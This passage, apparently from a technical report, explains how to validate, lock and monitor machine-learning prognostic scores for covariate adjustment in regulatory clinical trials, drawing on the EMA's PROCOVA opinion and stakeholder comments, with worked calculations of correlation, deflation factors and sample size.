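A regulator could also check whether the change in the p-value is plausible without understanding the model. Adjustment reduces the standard error by an amount that depends on the score's correlation with the outcome, and chance imbalances in the score have to account for the rest of the change. For a large trial with a continuous outcome and no other covariates, the calculation gives:

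| Correlation in the trial | Chance of the estimate moving at least this far, in either direction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 9,000 |

The case is unremarkable if the correlation is 0.4 or 0.5, but a regulator should suspect leakage or an error in the analysis if it is 0.2.

Regulators need to know which data trained the model, which inputs it uses, when staff measured those inputs and when the developers finalised the model. A sponsor can document all of this for a neural network even if nobody can explain its individual predictions. Brandt objected to proposals that would let developers keep the model confidential and give sponsors only the scores. That objection is stronger than the one about interpretability, because secrecy would make it hard for anyone outside the company to check for leakage.

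An interpretable model also lets doctors see what it relies on. If a score depends heavily on a treatment that is going out of use, doctors may predict that the score will fail in the new trial. Testing the model on recent patients can reveal the same weakness, but only if suitable data exist.

EFSPI suggested that companies could agree on common scores and publish them. Companies might train a shared model by federated learning, in which each company keeps its patient records and shares only what the model has learned from them. Common scores would address the concern about each company having its own, and assessors could become familiar with a few widely used models.

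EFSPI also defended smaller trials, arguing that a score can make a study feasible without changing its population or endpoint. Companies otherwise tend to reduce sample sizes by narrowing the entry criteria or choosing a different outcome, which may make the results less relevant to ordinary patients. This is a good argument for rare diseases, where a full-sized trial may be impossible. The objection about safety data still stands, because a trial with fewer patients on the drug detects fewer side effects.

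If enough patients are available, a sponsor can enrol as many as it would without the score and use the score only to increase power. The trial would then collect just as much safety data.

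## How to validate a score before a regulatory trial

A sponsor that relies on a prognostic score to enrol fewer patients needs to know in advance how strongly the score will correlate with their outcomes. A sponsor risks little from a bad score if it enrols a full-sized trial. The EMA did not qualify a procedure for training the model, but Unlearn wrote a handbook for trial statisticians in response to the agency's questions. General standards for medical prediction models provide some of the missing guidance.

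TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that developers should report about a prediction model. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge a model's quality, risk of bias and suitability for the intended patients. When the EMA asked for comments on PROCOVA in 2022, Novartis and Junfeng Wang, a researcher at Utrecht University, recommended earlier tools in the same families. The agency agreed that established tools would be valuable but did not name any in its opinion.

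Both standards stress calibration, but it matters much less for ANCOVA because the regression re-estimates the level and scale of the score. A calibration plot is still useful because it shows whether outcomes rise in a straight line with the score. If the relationship is curved, ANCOVA's single coefficient will miss some of the score's information. Calibration becomes essential if the sponsor plans a Bayesian analysis that relies on the average prediction being accurate.

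### Define the patients, the outcome and the control treatment

The sponsor first specifies who will be eligible, which outcome the trial will measure and when, and what the control group will receive. A score that predicts decline over 12 months may predict decline over 18 months less well, and a model developed for one cognitive test may be of little use for another.

The control treatment needs particular care when the historical data come from observational studies because, as Wang pointed out to the EMA, patients in those studies receive no placebo. If a placebo improved all patients' outcomes equally, b0 would absorb the difference. But if it mainly helped people with mild disease, a model trained on untreated patients would have learned the wrong relationship between severity and outcome, and R would fall. Unlearn's Alzheimer's data combined control groups from trials with patients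 from observational studies, so its R was an average over both settings.

The EMA expects the primary analysis to include everyone randomised, even those who drop out. The sponsor should therefore include historical patients who dropped out in the validation, and handle their missing outcomes the same way the trial will.

### Separate the data and match the patients

Developers need three groups of historical patients. They fit candidate models to the training group, use the tuning group to choose among models and settings, and estimate R in the validation group. If they try 20 models on the validation patients and keep the best, they have used those patients for tuning, and its estimated R will tend to be too high.

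All of a person's records should go in either the training group or the validation group. Unlearn's dataset contained 34,224 visits by 6,919 people, according to its *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)*. Dividing the visits at random would have put many people in both groups. Developers should also look for people who joined more than one study. They should select inputs and calculate the averages used to fill in missing values without using the validation group.

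The validation patients should resemble those the trial will enrol. Unlearn reproduces the handbook's rules in its *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021*. For a trial in people over 65 with severe disease, the validation data should exclude anyone aged 65 or younger and anyone with mild or moderate disease. Sponsors should also match on other characteristics likely to predict the outcome, such as time since symptoms began and known biomarkers.

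Matching can remove most of the available patients. Unlearn held back 30% of its Alzheimer's dataset, or about 2,080 people, but only 345 of them matched the trial and had the necessary outcome data.

Skipping this step can cause a larger error than estimating R poorly. In the 345 matched patients, the 18-month change in the main cognitive test had a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Schuler and colleagues planned a version of the same trial using their whole historical dataset, in which the standard deviation was 7.9. It was probably lower because about a quarter of the people in that dataset had mild cognitive impairment rather than Alzheimer's disease. A trial planned for 80% power with a standard deviation of 7.9 would have about 68% power if the true value were 9.1.

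### What internal and external validation miss

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data. Cross-validation does this by splitting the patients the way cross-fitting does.

The bootstrap estimates optimism more directly. Developers draw a sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They repeat the whole modelling process on this sample, then measure the resulting model's R in the sample and in the original patients. R is usually higher in the sample because the model has fitted its chance features. Developers average the difference over a few hundred repetitions and subtract the average from the final model's R on its training data.

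Both methods detect overfitting, but neither shows how the model would perform in different hospitals, with different staff rating symptoms, or after standard care changes. Holding back a random group of patients has the same limitation. Unlearn's 345 validation patients came from the same databases as its training patients, so the R of 0.43 was an internal estimate.

External validation tests the fixed model on patients from a source not used to develop it. Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues describe how Novo Nordisk trained its diabetes model on 15 trials and tested it on a sixteenth. Such a test can reveal differences between studies, but one success may be luck. It also cannot show how well the score will predict outcomes on a new drug or after future changes in care.

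The EMA prefers external validation but acknowledges that suitable data may not exist. Developers with several historical studies can leave out each one in turn, train the model on the others and test it on the one left out. These tests show how much R varies from study to study, and developers can still train the final model on data from every patient.

Suppose R averages 0.40 across the omitted studies, with a standard deviation of 0.08 after allowing for chance variation within each study. If R is roughly normally distributed across studies, about 95% of new trials would have an R between 0.24 and 0.56. Adding patients to the existing studies would not narrow that range, because it reflects real differences between studies. A sponsor should also check whether R has been falling in the most recent studies.

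### Estimate R and its uncertainty

The handbook uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the outcomes follow a straight line as the score rises. In ordinary PROCOVA, the gain in precision depends on this correlation because ANCOVA fits a straight line. Pfizer suggested replacing it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores with the order of the outcomes. This would be a mistake for ordinary PROCOVA, because a score could rank patients perfectly and still have a Pearson correlation well below 1.

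To calculate a confidence interval for R, statisticians usually transform it to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + R)/(1 − R)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For Unlearn's R of 0.43 in 345 patients, z is 0.460 with a standard error of 0.054, which gives a 95% interval for z of 0.354 to 0.566. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for R of about 0.34 to 0.51. By the 1 − R² rule, the score could therefore reduce the required sample size by 12% to 26%, with a best estimate of 18%.

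| Validation patients | 95% interval if the estimated R is 0.43 | Saving in sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 to 0.58 | 7% to 33% |
| 345 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 12% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 14% to 23% |

These intervals cover only sampling error, so they apply to the trial only if its patients are just like the validation patients. Wang asked for the planning step to account for the interval or the number of validation patients, and Novartis asked Unlearn to report intervals for its correlations. The EMA agreed that this information could be valuable but left Unlearn's text unchanged.

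An unusually high R also needs checking. According to Schuler and colleagues, folk wisdom among biostatisticians is that a good prognostic model has an R² between 0.1 and 0.3, or an R between about 0.32 and 0.55. Some outcomes are more predictable, especially if the baseline value of the outcome is an input. But an R of 0.8 could also mean that the validation patients were in the training data or that an input contains information from after baseline.

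The handbook's next test compares R in the validation patients with R in the training patients. If the validation R is less than 90% of the training R, the planners should make a larger allowance for error. A model with an R of 0.46 in training and 0.43 in validation would pass, because 0.43 is 93% of 0.46. With 345 validation patients, however, the 95% interval for the validation R runs from 74% to 111% of the training R, so the test can easily give the wrong result.

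The 90% rule is also a poor way to compare different kinds of model. A random forest with fully grown trees fits its training data almost perfectly, so its training R may be close to 1. It would then fail the test even with a useful validation R of 0.43, while a weak linear model with an R of 0.21 in training and 0.20 in validation would pass. Developers can make the comparison fairer for a forest by predicting each training patient's outcome using only the trees that were not fitted to that patient.

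### Compare the score with ordinary covariates

The sponsor must then choose between no adjustment, ANCOVA with ordinary covariates, and ANCOVA with the score. The handbook compares the last two with this formula:

saving = 1 − (1 − B²)/(1 − A²)

B is the score's correlation with the outcome, multiplied by λ. A is the outcome's correlation with the best single covariate or with a linear combination of a few covariates. Setting A to zero compares adjusting for the score with not adjusting.

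In Schuler and colleagues' Alzheimer's data, the correlations were 0.44 for the random forest score and 0.39 for the best single covariate. If the planners do not deflate the score's correlation, it saves

1 − (1 − 0.44²)/(1 − 0.39²) = 4.9%

With λ = 0.9, B falls to 0.396 and the saving falls to 0.6%. The handbook suggests that a single covariate may not need deflating, because nobody has fitted a model to it.

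Schuler and colleagues compared adjusting for the score with not adjusting at all, and they did not deflate the score's correlation. On that basis, their planned trial shrank from 402 patients to 321. With λ = 0.9, it would need about 340. Adjusting only for the single covariate would also require about 340 patients, without any machine learning or any historical data beyond what the planners needed to estimate A.

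The formula compares adjusting for the score alone with adjusting for the covariate alone, but a trial can adjust for both. The extra benefit then depends on how much the two overlap. If their correlation were 0.7, using both would save 6.4% compared with the covariate alone, or 3.5% after deflating B. If the score captured everything useful in the covariate, adding the covariate would bring no gain. Developers can measure the combined benefit by fitting the trial's planned regression, without the treatment term, to the validation patients' data.

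A large set of covariates warrants the same caution as a model. In Schuler and colleagues' re-analysis of the DHA trial, adjusting for 37 covariates and their interactions with treatment narrowed the confidence interval from ±2.02 points to ±1.72, and adding the score narrowed it only to ±1.69. But estimating so many coefficients in a few hundred patients makes the estimated treatment effect less precise, and uncorrected robust standard errors do not fully reflect this loss. For a combination of covariates, the handbook therefore suggests estimating A in separate data and applying the same λ as for the score.

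Two academic statisticians, Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt, went further and advised the EMA against PROCOVA despite its validity. They preferred methods that learn from the trial's own data, because a model built on historical data loses efficiency when the relationship between covariates and outcome has changed. The EMA replied that a lack of evidence for historical data was not a reason to recommend against using it, and that a direct comparison would be valuable. The earlier simulations suggest that the objection is strongest for trials with more than about 100 patients and a drug effect that varies between patients.

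For most large trials, ordinary ANCOVA is a reasonable default. The score is worth adding if it improves precision beyond the usual covariates in matched validation patients. An unadjusted analysis makes sense mainly in a very small trial where nothing measured at baseline predicts the outcome well.

### Choose the deflation factor

The handbook bases λ mainly on how many validation datasets support the estimate of R.

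| Evidence | Suggested λ |
|---|---|
| Similar R in the training data and in two or more matched validation datasets | About 0.95 |
| Similar R in the training data and in one matched validation dataset | About 0.90 |
| Validation R less than 90% of training R | Lower than 0.90, or validate again |
| No separate validation data | PROCOVA not recommended |

Unlearn had earlier suggested a λ such as 0.5 for models trained and validated on the same data. Because the expected saving is proportional to R², a λ of 0.5 cuts it to a quarter. The handbook's final advice is safer, since an R calculated from a flexible model's training data may be far more than twice the true value.

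λ is sometimes described as a correction for overfitting, but a proper validation R already excludes the optimism from training. What remains is sampling error and the difference between the validation patients and the trial. The handbook's values do not depend directly on either. They would be the same for 100 validation patients as for 10,000.

In Unlearn's example, λ = 0.9 lowered the planned correlation from 0.43 to 0.39. If the true correlation were 0.39, a sample of 345 patients would produce an estimate of 0.43 or higher about one time in six. The sponsor would need a λ of about 0.79 to plan with the lower end of the 95% interval.

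A sponsor with several historical studies can base λ on how much R varied between them. In the invented example with an average R of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08, nine out of ten new trials would have an R above about 0.30. Planning for 0.30 means using a λ of 0.75. This assumes that the new trial will differ from past studies no more than they differed from one another.

The handbook recommends further analyses with λ reduced by about 0.05 for each of three problems: standard care has changed significantly since the validation data were collected, the trial will be missing important inputs more often or in a different pattern than the validation data, and the score includes a biomarker that identifies patients likely to respond to the drug. If the score includes such a biomarker, planners should use a lower λ for the treated group than for the control group.

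Reductions of 0.05 are small compared with some of the failures described earlier. In the re-analysis of the donepezil trial, the correlation in treated patients was one-fifth of that in the placebo group, equivalent to an additional λ of 0.2. In Unlearn's simulation of shifted patients, the drop in precision was equivalent to a λ of about 0.4.

As an additional safeguard, Wang proposed capping the planned correlation at 0.6 or even 0.4, which would limit the reduction in sample size to 36% or 16%. The EMA agreed that trials must not become too small but preferred not to set a number, because the right minimum also depends on the trial's other purposes. A cap would not protect a sponsor whose score had a true correlation of 0.1.

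### Test the sample size against worse assumptions

The EMA warned that λ may not cover every uncertainty that affects the sample size. It preferred that sponsors calculate power under a range of assumptions.

Unlearn's planning formula allows a different λ in each group. If the outcomes have the same standard deviation in both groups, the variance falls by a fraction 2ab − a², where

a = R[(1 − π)λ₀ + πλ₁] and b = R[πλ₀ + (1 − π)λ₁]

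λ₀ and λ₁ are the deflation factors for the control and drug groups, and π is the proportion of patients on the drug. The table applies this to Unlearn's Alzheimer's example, with an estimated R of 0.43 and three-fifths of patients on the drug. The trial would need 400 patients without adjustment, and the sponsor plans to enrol 340.

| What turns out to be true | Patients needed for 80% power | Power with 340 patients |
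|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9, as planned | 340 | 80% |
| λ = 0.85 in both groups | 347 | 79% |
| λ = 0.75 in both groups | 358 | 78% |
| λ = 0.9 on control, 0.2 on the drug | 373 | 76% |
| The score is useless | 400 | 73% |
| λ = 0.9, but the standard deviation is 10% larger | 412 | 72% |
| The score is useless and the standard deviation is 10% larger | 484 | 65% |

Reducing λ by 0.05 barely changes the result, so a sponsor that ran only the handbook's suggested analyses would learn little. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% reduces power slightly more than losing the score altogether. The handbook includes a second factor, γ, to inflate the standard deviation, but Unlearn set it to 1 in its example, which made no allowance for this error.

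A table like this cannot show which scenarios are likely. The EMA recommends simulating in advance the differences between the training population and the trial. Developers could, for example, resample the validation patients so that more of them are older or have severe disease, then recalculate R and the standard deviation. They could also restrict the validation to patients treated since the latest change in standard care, if there are enough of them.

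The sponsor can then choose a sample size that gives acceptable power in the worst scenario it considers realistic. Here, 373 patients would be enough even if the score predicts outcomes poorly in patients taking the drug, which is 27 fewer than the trial would need without adjustment.

### Plan for missing inputs

A trial often lacks some of the measurements that a model uses. Unlearn chose 63 inputs for its Alzheimer's models without checking which ones the DHA trial had recorded. Seven of them, including amyloid status and a test of delayed word recall, were missing for every participant. For the random forest, Unlearn replaced each missing value with the average from the training data.

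Replacing everyone's value for an input with the same number does not bias the treatment effect, but it can reduce R because it removes any information in that input. Developers can measure the loss before the trial by deleting the inputs the trial won't collect from the validation patients' records, filling them in with the planned rule and recalculating R. This is more informative than subtracting 0.05 from λ. If R falls too far, the sponsor can add the missing measurement to the trial or train a model without it.

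Values missing for only a few patients also need a rule. The EMA says multiple imputation could be preferable when little data is missing. With this method, statisticians fill each gap several times with plausible values, analyse each completed dataset and combine the results. A single fixed replacement is easier to lock and reproduce, and also keeps the estimate valid. With either method, patients who lack an input should stay in the analysis.

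MSD argued that collecting every input in a future trial was unrealistic, but the EMA disagreed. The difficulty probably depends on the inputs, since age and routine blood tests are easy to collect but a spinal fluid test may be impractical at some hospitals. A model with ten easily collected inputs may therefore be more useful than one with 63, even if its R is slightly lower when no data are missing.

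### Lock the model and the analysis

Novartis asked the EMA how a sponsor could specify in advance a complex prognostic model that may be impossible to write out in a protocol, and how anyone could prove that the model had not changed. The agency agreed that explaining such models could be difficult and stressed the need to specify the analysis in advance, but did not describe a method.

The sponsor can record a cryptographic hash of the model file in the statistical analysis plan. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so a regulator can check later that the sponsor used the same model. The sponsor should also archive the file, because the hash is only useful if someone can still run the model.

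Scores depend on the software and the way data are prepared, as well as on the model file. A different version of a software library can change how the program handles missing values or rounds numbers, and a trial database may record weight in pounds when the model expects kilograms. The locked package should therefore include the code that prepares the data, the versions of all software, the units and allowed range of each input, and any limits on extreme scores. A simple test is to score a set of invented patients on the trial's computers and check that the results match their known scores.

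The package should also state when to measure each input, because a score must use only values from before randomisation. Unlearn's 63 variables, for example, included serious adverse events, which trials mostly record after treatment begins.

If a generative model produces the score, the sponsor should also fix the number of simulations per patient and the random seed, the starting number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable. Unlearn's deep learning model, for example, can simulate many possible futures for a patient, and the score is their average. Averaging too few simulations leaves random noise in the score. Suppose a score would have an R of 0.43 with unlimited simulations and the model represents the remaining uncertainty correctly. With 10 simulations per patient, R would fall to about 0.36, while with 1,000 it would be almost unchanged.

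A model that runs on an outside company's servers is harder to lock, because the company may update or withdraw it during a trial that lasts several years. A sponsor can avoid this by obtaining a copy of the model or calculating each patient's score soon after enrolment. A copy is better, since it also lets a regulator recalculate the scores. In slides from 2023, Brandt listed reproducibility among the open questions about scores from complex models.

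The handbook requires all choices about PROCOVA to be specified in the protocol, and in the statistical analysis plan before database lock, when staff stop changing the trial's data. The model can be locked earlier, before the first patient enrols, which is safer and easier to verify.

The plan should name the exact regression, including any ordinary covariates and the factors used to stratify randomisation. The handbook says to include those factors as covariates but not to stratify by the score. The plan should also state how the standard error will be calculated. For ANCOVA, Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues recommend a robust version called HC3, which divides each residual by 1 − h before squaring it. This is a stronger small-sample correction than the one described earlier.

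Finally, the sponsor should list the diagnostics it will report whatever the result. These include the distribution of scores in each group, the observed R in each group, a plot of outcomes against scores and the influence of individual patients. Reporting the unadjusted analysis and ordinary ANCOVA alongside the main result shows how much the score mattered.

### Check the assumptions while the trial is running

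Statisticians can detect some problems before any outcomes arrive. After the first 100 patients enrol, they can check how many inputs are missing, whether the scores fall in the expected range, and how the spread of scores compares with the validation data. The International Society for Clinical Biostatistics told the EMA that R depends on the distribution of scores among the people a trial recruits. A narrower spread suggests a lower R, although power may not fall if the outcomes also vary less.

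Once enough outcomes are available, the sponsor can re-estimate the sample size without revealing who received the drug. A statistician fits the planned regression to all patients together, leaving out the treatment term, and compares the residual variance with the planned value. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, allows sponsors to revise the sample size after such a blinded check. They must justify the change, explain how they preserved the blinding, and address whether the change affects the type I error rate. Any effect on that rate is usually very small because nobody has compared the groups.

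In Unlearn's example, the outcome variance was 9.1², or 82.8, and a correlation of 0.39 should reduce the residual variance to about 70. If the first 150 patients with outcomes have a residual variance of 80 instead, the required sample size rises in proportion, from 340 to about 386. The sponsor does not need to know whether a low correlation or a large standard deviation caused the increase, because the residual variance reflects both.

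If the drug works, leaving out the treatment term increases the residual variance. With the assumed benefit of 3.1 points, the variance rises by about 2.3, or 3% of the planned value, so the check slightly overestimates the number of patients needed.

Sampling error is a bigger limitation. With 150 patients and normally distributed outcomes, a variance estimate of 80 is compatible with a true variance from about 64 to 102, which includes the planned value of 70. The sponsor should specify in advance when it will check the variance, which formula it will use and the maximum sample size. Allowing only increases in sample size avoids shrinking the trial because an early estimate was low by chance.

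Timing may make the check impossible in slow diseases. If a trial recruits 340 people at a steady rate over two years and measures the outcome after 18 months, only about 85 will have outcomes when recruitment ends. The sponsor could extend recruitment or use an earlier measurement, such as decline at six months, to judge whether the score is working. A score may predict six-month decline better or worse than the 18-month outcome, so developers should first use the historical data to check how well R at six months indicates R at 18 months.
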